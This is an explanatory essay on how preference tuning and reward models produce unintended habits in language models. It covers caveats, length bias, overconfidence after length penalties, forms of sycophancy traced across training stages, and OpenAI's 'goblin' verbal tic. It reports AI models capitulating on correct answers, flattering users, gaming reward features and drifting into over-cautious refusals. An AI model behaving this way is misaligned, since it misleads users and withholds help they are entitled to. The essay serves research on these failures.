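A habit can persist even when the reward model penalizes it. The multiplier *e*<sup>*w*/β</sup> also applies when *w* is negative. Suppose 90% of a model's answers contain a caveat before preference tuning, odds of 9 to 1, and *w*/β is −2. The odds fall to about 1.2 to 1, so 55% of answers still contain a caveat. Someone who looked only at the finished model might wrongly conclude that the reward model favored caveats.

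The caveats would then need another explanation. One candidate is supervised fine-tuning. If every health answer in the example conversations ended with advice to see a doctor, the model would learn to do the same by predicting the text, without any reward score. Another is safety training, in which developers teach a model to be careful with risky requests. They may reward caution there on purpose, and some of it could spread through the shared weights to answers about tax returns and sorting functions. A third possibility is that the reward model gives lower scores to "I'm not sure" in general but higher scores to medical answers that include a referral.

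Any of these could produce the same transcript. Fein and colleagues did not examine what policies learn from the reward models they tested, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. A developer could come much closer to distinguishing them by counting caveats in the same model's answers after each stage of training, with separate counts for stated uncertainty, vagueness and referrals.

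Training models to reason at length may be another source of hedging. Lamparth and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that this training leads models to express uncertainty as they backtrack and try alternatives. But that uncertainty appears in the reasoning and may not carry over to the final answer.

A model that often adds caveats can also be overconfident. When Lamparth and colleagues gave trivia questions to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and asked how likely each answer was to be right, its average stated confidence was 81%, but it got 56% of the questions right. If a model like this added "you may want to verify this" to every reply, users still couldn't tell which answers were doubtful.

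### Removing a bias from the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without any retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and then computes the score from that list. We can treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions. If padded answers tend to lie to one side of concise ones, a direction in this space tracks padding.

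To find it, the researchers average the representations of the padded answers and subtract the average for the concise ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction **p**. They then remove from each new representation **h** whatever lies along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting α = 1 removes all of the component along **p**, and α = 0.5 removes half. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, the first tracking padding and the second tracking correctness. Then **p** would be (1, 0). With α = 1, an answer at (3, 4) would move to (0, 4), and padding could no longer affect its score.

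This worked well for length on most of the models. The AllenAI model's accuracy with padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones hardly changed. Skywork's Llama-based model improved by only about two points. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its score on concise answers, because it could no longer use length to pick the right answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

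The same method reduced the penalty on hedged answers to within four points of zero for all five models. Before the correction, Skywork's Llama-based model scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, almost regardless of whether it could rank the plain answers correctly. After the correction, it scored the direct version of the correct answer higher 65% of the time on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but only 34% of the time on the others. The reward model contained some information about its own reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden.

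This treatment worked poorly on sycophancy. The researchers had a user suggest an answer, then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing with it. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, this reduced how often Skywork's larger Qwen-based reward model gave in to a mistaken user from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, it also accepted the correction less often, 16.8% of the time instead of 57.0%. On mathematics, removing the direction made the AllenAI model accept correct suggestions far less often and mistaken ones more often.

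The direction captures agreement, which is often correct. To remove only the harmful part, the researchers would need a direction that separates agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with a correct one. They trained simple classifiers to look for such a direction and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at separating padded answers from concise ones, but between 0.49 and 0.77 at separating the two kinds of agreement.

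That comparison is somewhat too favorable to length, because separating useless length from informative length might be as hard as separating harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Padded and concise answers do look different on the page, whereas the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user is right.

The researchers found something similar when they attached confidence labels of "low", "medium" or "high" to answers. In the two Llama-based reward models, the preferred label already correlated somewhat with accuracy. Completely removing the label directions cut that correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 in one model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the other, while removing half left it intact or slightly higher. So the method works when a feature carries little useful information in the comparisons that matter, but when a feature carries more, removing the bias also removes some of that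 information.

### What a length penalty did to confidence

Even if a correction works on the reward model, the policy still has to train on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the projection method, studied a problem that can arise during this training. In *reward bias substitution*, as they call it, reducing the reward for one surface feature shifts the policy towards a related one.

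Their main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and Skywork's Llama-based reward model to score it. The algorithm was GRPO, which writes a small group of answers to each prompt, here four, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. To discourage length, the researchers changed the reward to

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

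With λ = 8, every extra hundred tokens subtracts eight points. The twelve training runs covered λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. The policies were then tested on new prompts, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
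| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty changed answer length as the researchers intended, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed level, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have been satisfied. But the policy got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence, and its confidence became less predictive of which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, which points to the penalty as the cause.

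Overconfidence increased mainly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. The fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and a rise in confidence accounted for the other four. The four seeds gave quite different results at λ = 8, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes were too small to be clear.

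Lamparth and colleagues offer an explanation for the shift. Models often hedge and elaborate when they are uncertain, which makes answers longer, and reward models score confident answers higher. A policy that has to keep its answers short can therefore drop the hedges first. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers did not count hedges or check whether reward had come to depend more on confidence during training. They used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The model did not become significantly more or less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it, so the shift didn't affect every feature that a reward model might score highly.

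In the unpenalised runs, answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, whereas Singhal and colleagues saw an increase from 100 to 230 on WebGPT. The newer reward model may be less biased towards length, but the newer runs were also short and capped answers at 256 tokens during training.

### Why fixed answers hide the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers to confirm that its scores no longer follow length and that it still picks the better answer in each pair. But the policy writes its own answers, and in those, length may correlate with different features than in the test set.

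A small calculation makes this concrete. Describe each answer by its length *L* and its confidence *C*, both measured from the starting policy's average, and let the reward be *aL* + *bC*. Suppose the starting policy's answers follow a bell-shaped distribution in which *C* has variance *v* and the covariance of *L* and *C* is *s*. The covariance is positive if longer answers tend to be more confident and negative if they tend to be less so. Applying the formula for the best policy shifts the average confidence by

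$$\frac{a\,s + b\,v}{\beta}$$

Setting *a* to zero removes the reward for length. The shift becomes *bv*/β, so average confidence changes by −*as*/β. If longer answers tend to hedge more, *s* is negative and the policy becomes more confident. If *s* is zero, confidence stays the same, and if *s* is positive, confidence falls.

The reward for confidence, *b*, is the same in all three cases. A check on fixed answers would also give the same result in each, because *s* is a property of the policy's own answers, which the check doesn't use. In this simple model, the length bonus was holding confidence down, so removing the bonus lets confidence rise without anything having to "move" from one feature to another.

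Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no score computed from a fixed collection of answers can be used to determine what effect a correction will have, even if the person doing the check knows the true quality of every answer. They describe four starting policies that share the same reward model, correction and collection of answers. The correction succeeds with two of the policies and makes answers worse with the other two. In one case of each pair, it also changes an unrelated feature.

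They also show a version of the gap with a method by Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to all prompts in one benchmark, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within single prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When the AllenAI model's corrected scores were used to pick the best of 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, the picks were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% using the uncorrected scores.

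The projection method did better on this test. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on that benchmark, although the answers then selected using the AllenAI model lost more comparisons than they won.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, none of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train policies or select answers, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. This would catch a shift among these features, but not a shift to a feature that wasn't measured.

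Released models show the kind of link between features that substitution needs. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models were replying to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and between posts. This is only a correlation, but it means a length penalty could favour replies that side with the user.

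A length penalty can also be followed by more caution instead of more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who used a similar penalty with other models and found that the policy drifted into over-cautious refusals late in training. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but did not compare the policy with one trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have been the cause. If it was, penalizing length could be a source of the excessive caution that users notice in finished assistants.

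## Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is harder to measure than the length of an answer, because the same sentence may flatter one user and correct another. The word also covers at least four behaviours.

The simplest is *praise*. The assistant tells the person with the sonnet that the last couplet is masterful, whatever the couplet is like.

An assistant shows *deference* when it changes its answer to match a claim in the user's question. Suppose the woman with the home office writes, "I think I can deduct my whole rent. Is that right?" If the assistant says yes but would have said no to a neutral question, it has deferred to her.

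*Capitulation* is agreement under pressure. For example, the assistant correctly tells a user that she can deduct only part of the rent. She replies "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, and the assistant changes its answer.

An assistant can also spare the user's self-image without saying anything false. If a man asks for advice after reading his partner's messages, the assistant might sympathise, avoid telling him what to do, and accept his description of the snooping as a precaution. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures this behaviour. Part of the benchmark draws on 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged that each poster was not in the wrong, and the benchmark retells each story from the other person's side. A model is siding with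 whoever is talking if it tells both narrators they did nothing wrong.

Only praise clearly fits the definition of a surface feature, because deleting "what an insightful question" leaves the answer intact. Agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 changes the answer itself. A reward for agreement depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the *f*(*y*) in the earlier derivation becomes *f*(*x*,*y*), which equals 1 when the answer endorses the user's view. The same factor, *e*<sup>*w*/β</sup>, then multiplies the odds of agreement whenever the user reveals a view. If we extend "reward artifact" to include features that depend on the prompt, we still need to know whether training rewards agreement and whether that single reward could explain all four behaviours.

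### Several mechanisms under one name

Agreement and praise could come from a single internal mechanism for pleasing the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with arithmetic problems and simple factual questions. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so ignorance couldn't explain why it agreed with a false claim. For each behaviour, they found a direction in the model's internal representations by subtracting averages, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models.

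In Qwen3-30B, one of Alibaba's models, the directions for agreeing with a mistaken user and with a correct user were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

To check that these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added each one to the model's internal state as it wrote. Adding the direction for mistaken agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one form of agreement by 7.9.

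The two forms of agreement differ in whether the answer is true, so their directions may partly reflect information in the model about the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open. The results on praise come mostly from artificial examples, because existing naturalistic benchmarks test agreement rather than praise.

Agreement seems to have more than one mechanism. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They took questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. Then they replaced the output of individual heads with their output from a prompt in which nobody stated an opinion, and checked whether the correct answer returned.

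In a Llama model, the user's opinion began to affect activations at the last position in the prompt around layer 12, several layers before the model's answer settled. A small set of attention heads carried this opinion signal, and switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted another. In Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

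An incidental result from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, also suggests that the label "sycophancy" covers different things. They wanted an instruction that would make a model abandon correct answers more often. Telling the model that it yields to social pressure and changes its answers when they are disputed raised the rate from 22.6% to 38.6%, but telling it that it is extremely sycophantic and always agrees with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points.

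These results suggest that sycophancy is several habits rather than one, at least in how models produce it. They don't show that the habits have separate causes, since one reward could strengthen several mechanisms, and a wider aim could in principle use all of them. They also create a problem for the persistence test. An observer might find that a model offers praise in conversations about poems, defers to users on tax questions and gives in during arguments about code. If the observer calls all three "sycophancy", one disposition seems to persist across three subjects, when the observer may have seen three different habits, each in only one subject.

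### The case that approval rewards agreement

The usual explanation for all of these behaviours is that people like agreement and that preference tuning passes this preference on to the model. An early source for this explanation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. The researchers described each pair of answers with 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which answer people had picked. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. People were also more likely to pick truthful answers.

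Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a pull makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the starting policy's answers that endorse it. Let *M*<sub>agree</sub> be the average of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> over those answers and *M*<sub>correct</sub> the same average over the rest. (β is again the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse of β in their paper.) At the best policy, the share of endorsing answers changes by

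$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(M_{\text{agree}} - M_{\text{correct}}\big)}{p\,M_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when *M*<sub>agree</sub> is larger. If the penalty is strong and the policy barely moves, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. With a weaker penalty, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, and a few of them can reverse the result.

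Suppose that 20% of answers endorse the false belief at the start and the rest correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten endorsements score 0, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 4, so endorsements average 0.4. Training with β = 10 lowers the share of endorsements to about 19%, but training with β = 1 raises it to 37%. A developer who checked only that corrections scored higher on average would not have foreseen that increase.

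The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters, because there is little to amplify if the starting policy almost never endorses the false belief. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between agreeing and correcting answers were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level, which by design does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting policy.

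The best-known case outside the laboratory seems to fit this account. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This is a developer's diagnosis of one update, and it doesn't explain the sycophancy the model already had.

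A larger study of human comparisons gives the account weaker support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since affirming a true claim isn't sycophancy.

In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Some of the preference was for appropriate agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the gaps in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena were about 14 points. But when Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters,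 the gap was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement. That seems right about the annotators, but preference tuning can amplify a small preference for agreement, as it can with length. Among the hh-rlhf pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, that preference would multiply the odds of agreement about 35-fold at the optimum with β = 0.1, compared with 2.7-fold for Community Alignment. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

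The same study found two other sources of agreement that don't depend on annotators' taste. One is the written instructions given to an automated judge. The researchers searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model on scores from judges told to emphasise or suppress those values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judges had been told to emphasise them. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. The other source is the context given to a finished model. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

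### Sycophancy before preference tuning

If training on approval creates sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before preference tuning. Testing this requires versions of a model saved after each training stage, which few developers release. Yang and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from three families that have these versions: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

They ran three benchmarks: SycEval, ELEPHANT and one by Perez and colleagues. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when given rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to citations. In the Perez benchmark, users describe themselves and their opinions before asking the model to choose between two positions. In all nine combinations of model family and benchmark, the supervised fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's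 score. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the agreement existed before preference tuning, because it measures from zero. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion benchmark. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference tuning. Measured from 50%, the earlier model had 83% of the later one's excess agreement. That is still most of it, so the main conclusion stands. On the same benchmark, OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the stage after preference tuning, when developers trained it on problems with checkable solutions.

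The researchers also looked for a sycophancy direction in each model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In two of the three families, examples for supervised fine-tuning activated it about as strongly as preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. But the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect, because preference tuning trains a model on the difference between two answers, and in all three families the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

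The OLMo 3 base model abandoned correct answers on SycEval 78% of the time, more often than any later version. It may have been more deferential, or just less sure of its answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by measuring two quantities on multiple-choice questions. The *lead* is how far, in log-odds, the model favors its own answer over the suggested one before it sees the suggestion. The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A push of 2 flips an answer with a lead of 1 but not an answer with a lead of 3, although the suggestion influenced the model equally in both cases.

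They measured 13 model versions from five lineages. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, so the finished models flipped less often on single questions even when suggestions pushed them just as hard. Differences between sources affected the base models in much the same way as the finished ones. For example, a professor's claim moved the base models more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons, repeated across lineages and datasets, the direction of the effect was the same for base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases.

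Some of this apparent deference may be a response to an option simply being mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B.

Capitulation followed a different pattern. The researchers let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, and they almost never changed them on the fifth of questions where the chosen answer had the largest lead over the alternatives. Finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers with the smallest leads and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

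When the user's reply named a wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question. Several switched about as often when they had strongly favored their original answer as when they had only slightly favored it. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance with disagreement, because a model that treated the user's claim as evidence would switch less often when it strongly favored its original answer. Qwen2.5 was an exception and did switch less often in those cases.

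Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a different conclusion about when capitulation begins. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, many from the middle of pretraining, and usually found both deference and capitulation before post-training. They asked for verdicts on short moral stories and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. They therefore challenged verdicts that the model might not have chosen, whereas Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the model had got right by itself. To allow for changes that would have happened anyway, Huang and Cai subtracted the rate at which the model changed its verdict after a neutral remark.

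Some base models have also seen text similar to the data used in supervised fine-tuning. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B was 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict when a user expressed an opposing opinion. Only 2,000 steps into the next stage, for which developers had added data containing instructions, the increase was 59 points. Anyone who assumes the base model has not seen such data will misidentify where the habit began.

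Post-training more clearly influenced *which* questions a model yielded on. The researchers tried to predict these questions for Tülu 3 8B from earlier and related models, after accounting for how each model behaved without pressure. Using Tülu's own preference-tuned checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. Two finished models can therefore have similar average scores but yield on different questions.

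### Learning to yield from pairs that don't show it

OLMo 3 7B provides the strongest evidence that preference tuning can make a model more likely to give in when challenged, although its preference data doesn't seem to favour agreement. Blank and colleagues gave each version of the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways without suggesting an alternative. The model abandoned 12% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning with DPO.

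About half of the DPO data came from a method called *delta learning*. Developers have a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) respond to the same prompt, then mark the strong model's answer as the winner without comparing the two. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the model abandoned 35% of its answers (38% in the paper's detailed results). When they reversed the labels so that the weak model's answers won, it abandoned 0.6%.

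The reversed run also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, compared with about 58% with the original labels. The model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong alternative. But the two runs used the same prompts and answers and had opposite effects on how the model responded to bare challenges, so the direction of the comparison must have mattered.

The researchers searched the data for examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations. Of these, 11 had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant abandoning a right answer to please the user. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view, and winning answers scored slightly lower than losing ones. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time. For this dataset, these results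 rule out the simplest version of the approval account, in which winning answers agree with users more often.

The contrast between the two models offers another explanation. If every winner comes from model *C* and every loser from model *R*, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely *C* is than *R* to write the answer:

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

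Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy moves towards whatever *C* does more often than *R*, even if *C* does it rarely. Suppose *C* uses a certain phrase in 2% of its answers, *R* uses it in 0.1%, and they differ in no other way. With β = 1, a policy that started at 2% would end up at about 29%, far above the rate of either model that wrote its data.

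The same thing happened with capitulation. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its answers in this test and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%, but the model trained on their answers abandoned well over 30%. The researchers trained 15 models on data from different pairs, and the logarithm of the ratio between the capitulation rates in each pair explained about three quarters of the variation in the results. Six other methods that contrast winners with losers raised capitulation about as much as DPO did, or more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers raised it less than half as much.

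The formula can't explain the whole effect, because it applies only to the training prompts, and almost none of them contained a challenge. The change must have spread to challenges through the shared weights. Perhaps each pair contains a faint trace of what makes the larger model different, such as its choice of words or the order of its points. Training on many thousands of pairs could then make the policy more like the larger model in general, including in how it responds to challenges. The experiments fit this explanation but don't isolate the features involved. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference, while training on a random sample of about 75,000 pairs produced nearly the full effect.

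A developer could therefore read every training pair, find nothing sycophantic, and still produce a model that abandons correct answers. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual quiz, so they don't show how much of the sycophancy in larger assistants arises this way.

### Why the studies disagree

Blank et al. and Yang et al. reach conclusions about preference tuning that seem to conflict, but they tested two of the same model families. The table shows how often each model gave the sycophantic response before and after tuning. The two rows about quiz answers come from Blank et al., and the others come from Yang et al.

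| What the test measures | OLMo 3 7B, before → after | Tülu 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct quiz answer when the user names no alternative | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Abandoning a correct quiz answer when the user names a wrong one | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Abandoning a correct answer after escalating rebuttals | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
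| Sparing the user's self-image | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

On most of these measures, preference tuning made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 less so. Much of this difference seems to come from how developers made the preference data, at least for capitulation. Tülu 3's developers had GPT models judge answers from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on delta-learning pairs instead, it abandoned 27% of its quiz answers, up from 11% before preference tuning.

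The measured change also depends on how strongly the user challenges the model. OLMo 3 gave in almost every time the user named a wrong answer, even before preference tuning, so that test left little room for an increase. SycEval's rebuttals, which add arguments and citations, may also have hidden a change that is clear when the user expresses only doubt.

Whether sycophancy counts as a reward artifact therefore depends on the behaviour and the model. Deference in base models can't be one, because they haven't yet been trained with a reward. They may have learned that text usually agrees with the claims around it, especially an expert's. The extra capitulation that OLMo 3 acquired through DPO was an unintended result of the preference signal. But it didn't come from anyone's liking for flattery, and the signal could reinforce the behaviour even if no single answer contained it. Users' approval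 remains a plausible source of sycophancy where they vote on responses to their own moral disputes, as in Chatbot Arena.

The level of sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning is the hardest to classify. No reward model scores answers at that stage, but Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already undergone preference tuning. A model trained on their answers could inherit a reward artifact from a training run that its developers never saw. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of the same base model on matched sets of conversations, one written by preference-tuned models and the other by people, and comparing how often each copy praises users, defers to them and gives in.

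## Verbal tics and their spread beyond the setting that was rewarded

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT was using the creatures in metaphors, and its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

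In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly linked to what the conversation needs. By that definition, mentioning a goblin isn't a tic in an answer about Tolkien, but it probably is in advice about a sorting function. Long answers and caveats could at least serve the user, but it is much harder to see how a goblin in coding advice would.

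### The Nerdy personality

A few months later, the creatures appeared even more often in GPT-5.4's answers, and this time OpenAI could see where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On those figures, Nerdy answers averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the word as answers without that prompt.

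The prompt could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins without being trained to. OpenAI therefore also examined the rewards. It compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

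The audit doesn't establish that adding a goblin to an answer would have raised its score, because two answers to the same task can differ in other ways too. An answer that calls a bug "a little goblin" is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To isolate the effect of the goblins, OpenAI would have had to edit the creatures out of the answers and score them again, as the studies of counterfactual pairs did. But whether the goblins themselves raised the score hardly matters for the spread of the tic, because training makes answers with goblins more probable if they score higher for any reason.

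### Growth where the reward didn't apply

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, mentions of the creatures rose under that prompt, and "by nearly the same relative proportion" without it.

The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this spread, because it treats each prompt separately. If mentioning goblins earned a bonus only under the Nerdy prompt, the best policy would mention them more often under that prompt and leave its other answers unchanged.

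Shared weights could explain the spread. To choose the next token, a model computes a number called a logit for every candidate and converts these numbers into probabilities. Adding *c* to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by *e*<sup>*c*</sup>. Perhaps the easiest way for training to get more goblins out of Nerdy prompts was to raise the logit for "goblin" by about the same amount in every context. Suppose one in 100 Nerdy answers and one in 10,000 ordinary answers mentioned a goblin at first. If both rates then tripled, the habit would still be heavily concentrated under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI observed this combination of equal relative growth and heavy concentration. It doesn't say what changed inside the network, so this is only one possible mechanism.

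Little would have pushed the ordinary rate back down. In this example, tripling that rate adds only about 0.0001 to the KL divergence, so the KL penalty would hardly change.

### How the tic reached the next model

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. That drop is weak evidence of a change in the model's weights, because removing a prompt that produced most of them would lower the count even if the model stayed the same. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

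OpenAI explains this with a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

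A model trained on a fair sample of its own answers would mention goblins about as often as before, but developers may keep only the answers that score well, which can amplify the tic. Suppose 2% of answers mention a goblin, and a developer keeps 40% of those but only 25% of the rest. Goblins then appear in 3.2% of the examples. If the next model matches that rate and the developer selects in the same way, the figure becomes 5.0%. Removing the reward at that point would stop the growth, but the next model would still learn a rate of 5% from the examples.

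Developers can also amplify a tic by taking answers written under one prompt and using them as training examples with that prompt removed. That would teach the model to give Nerdy answers to people who never chose the Nerdy personality. OpenAI doesn't describe how it selected the reused answers, so either process could have occurred.

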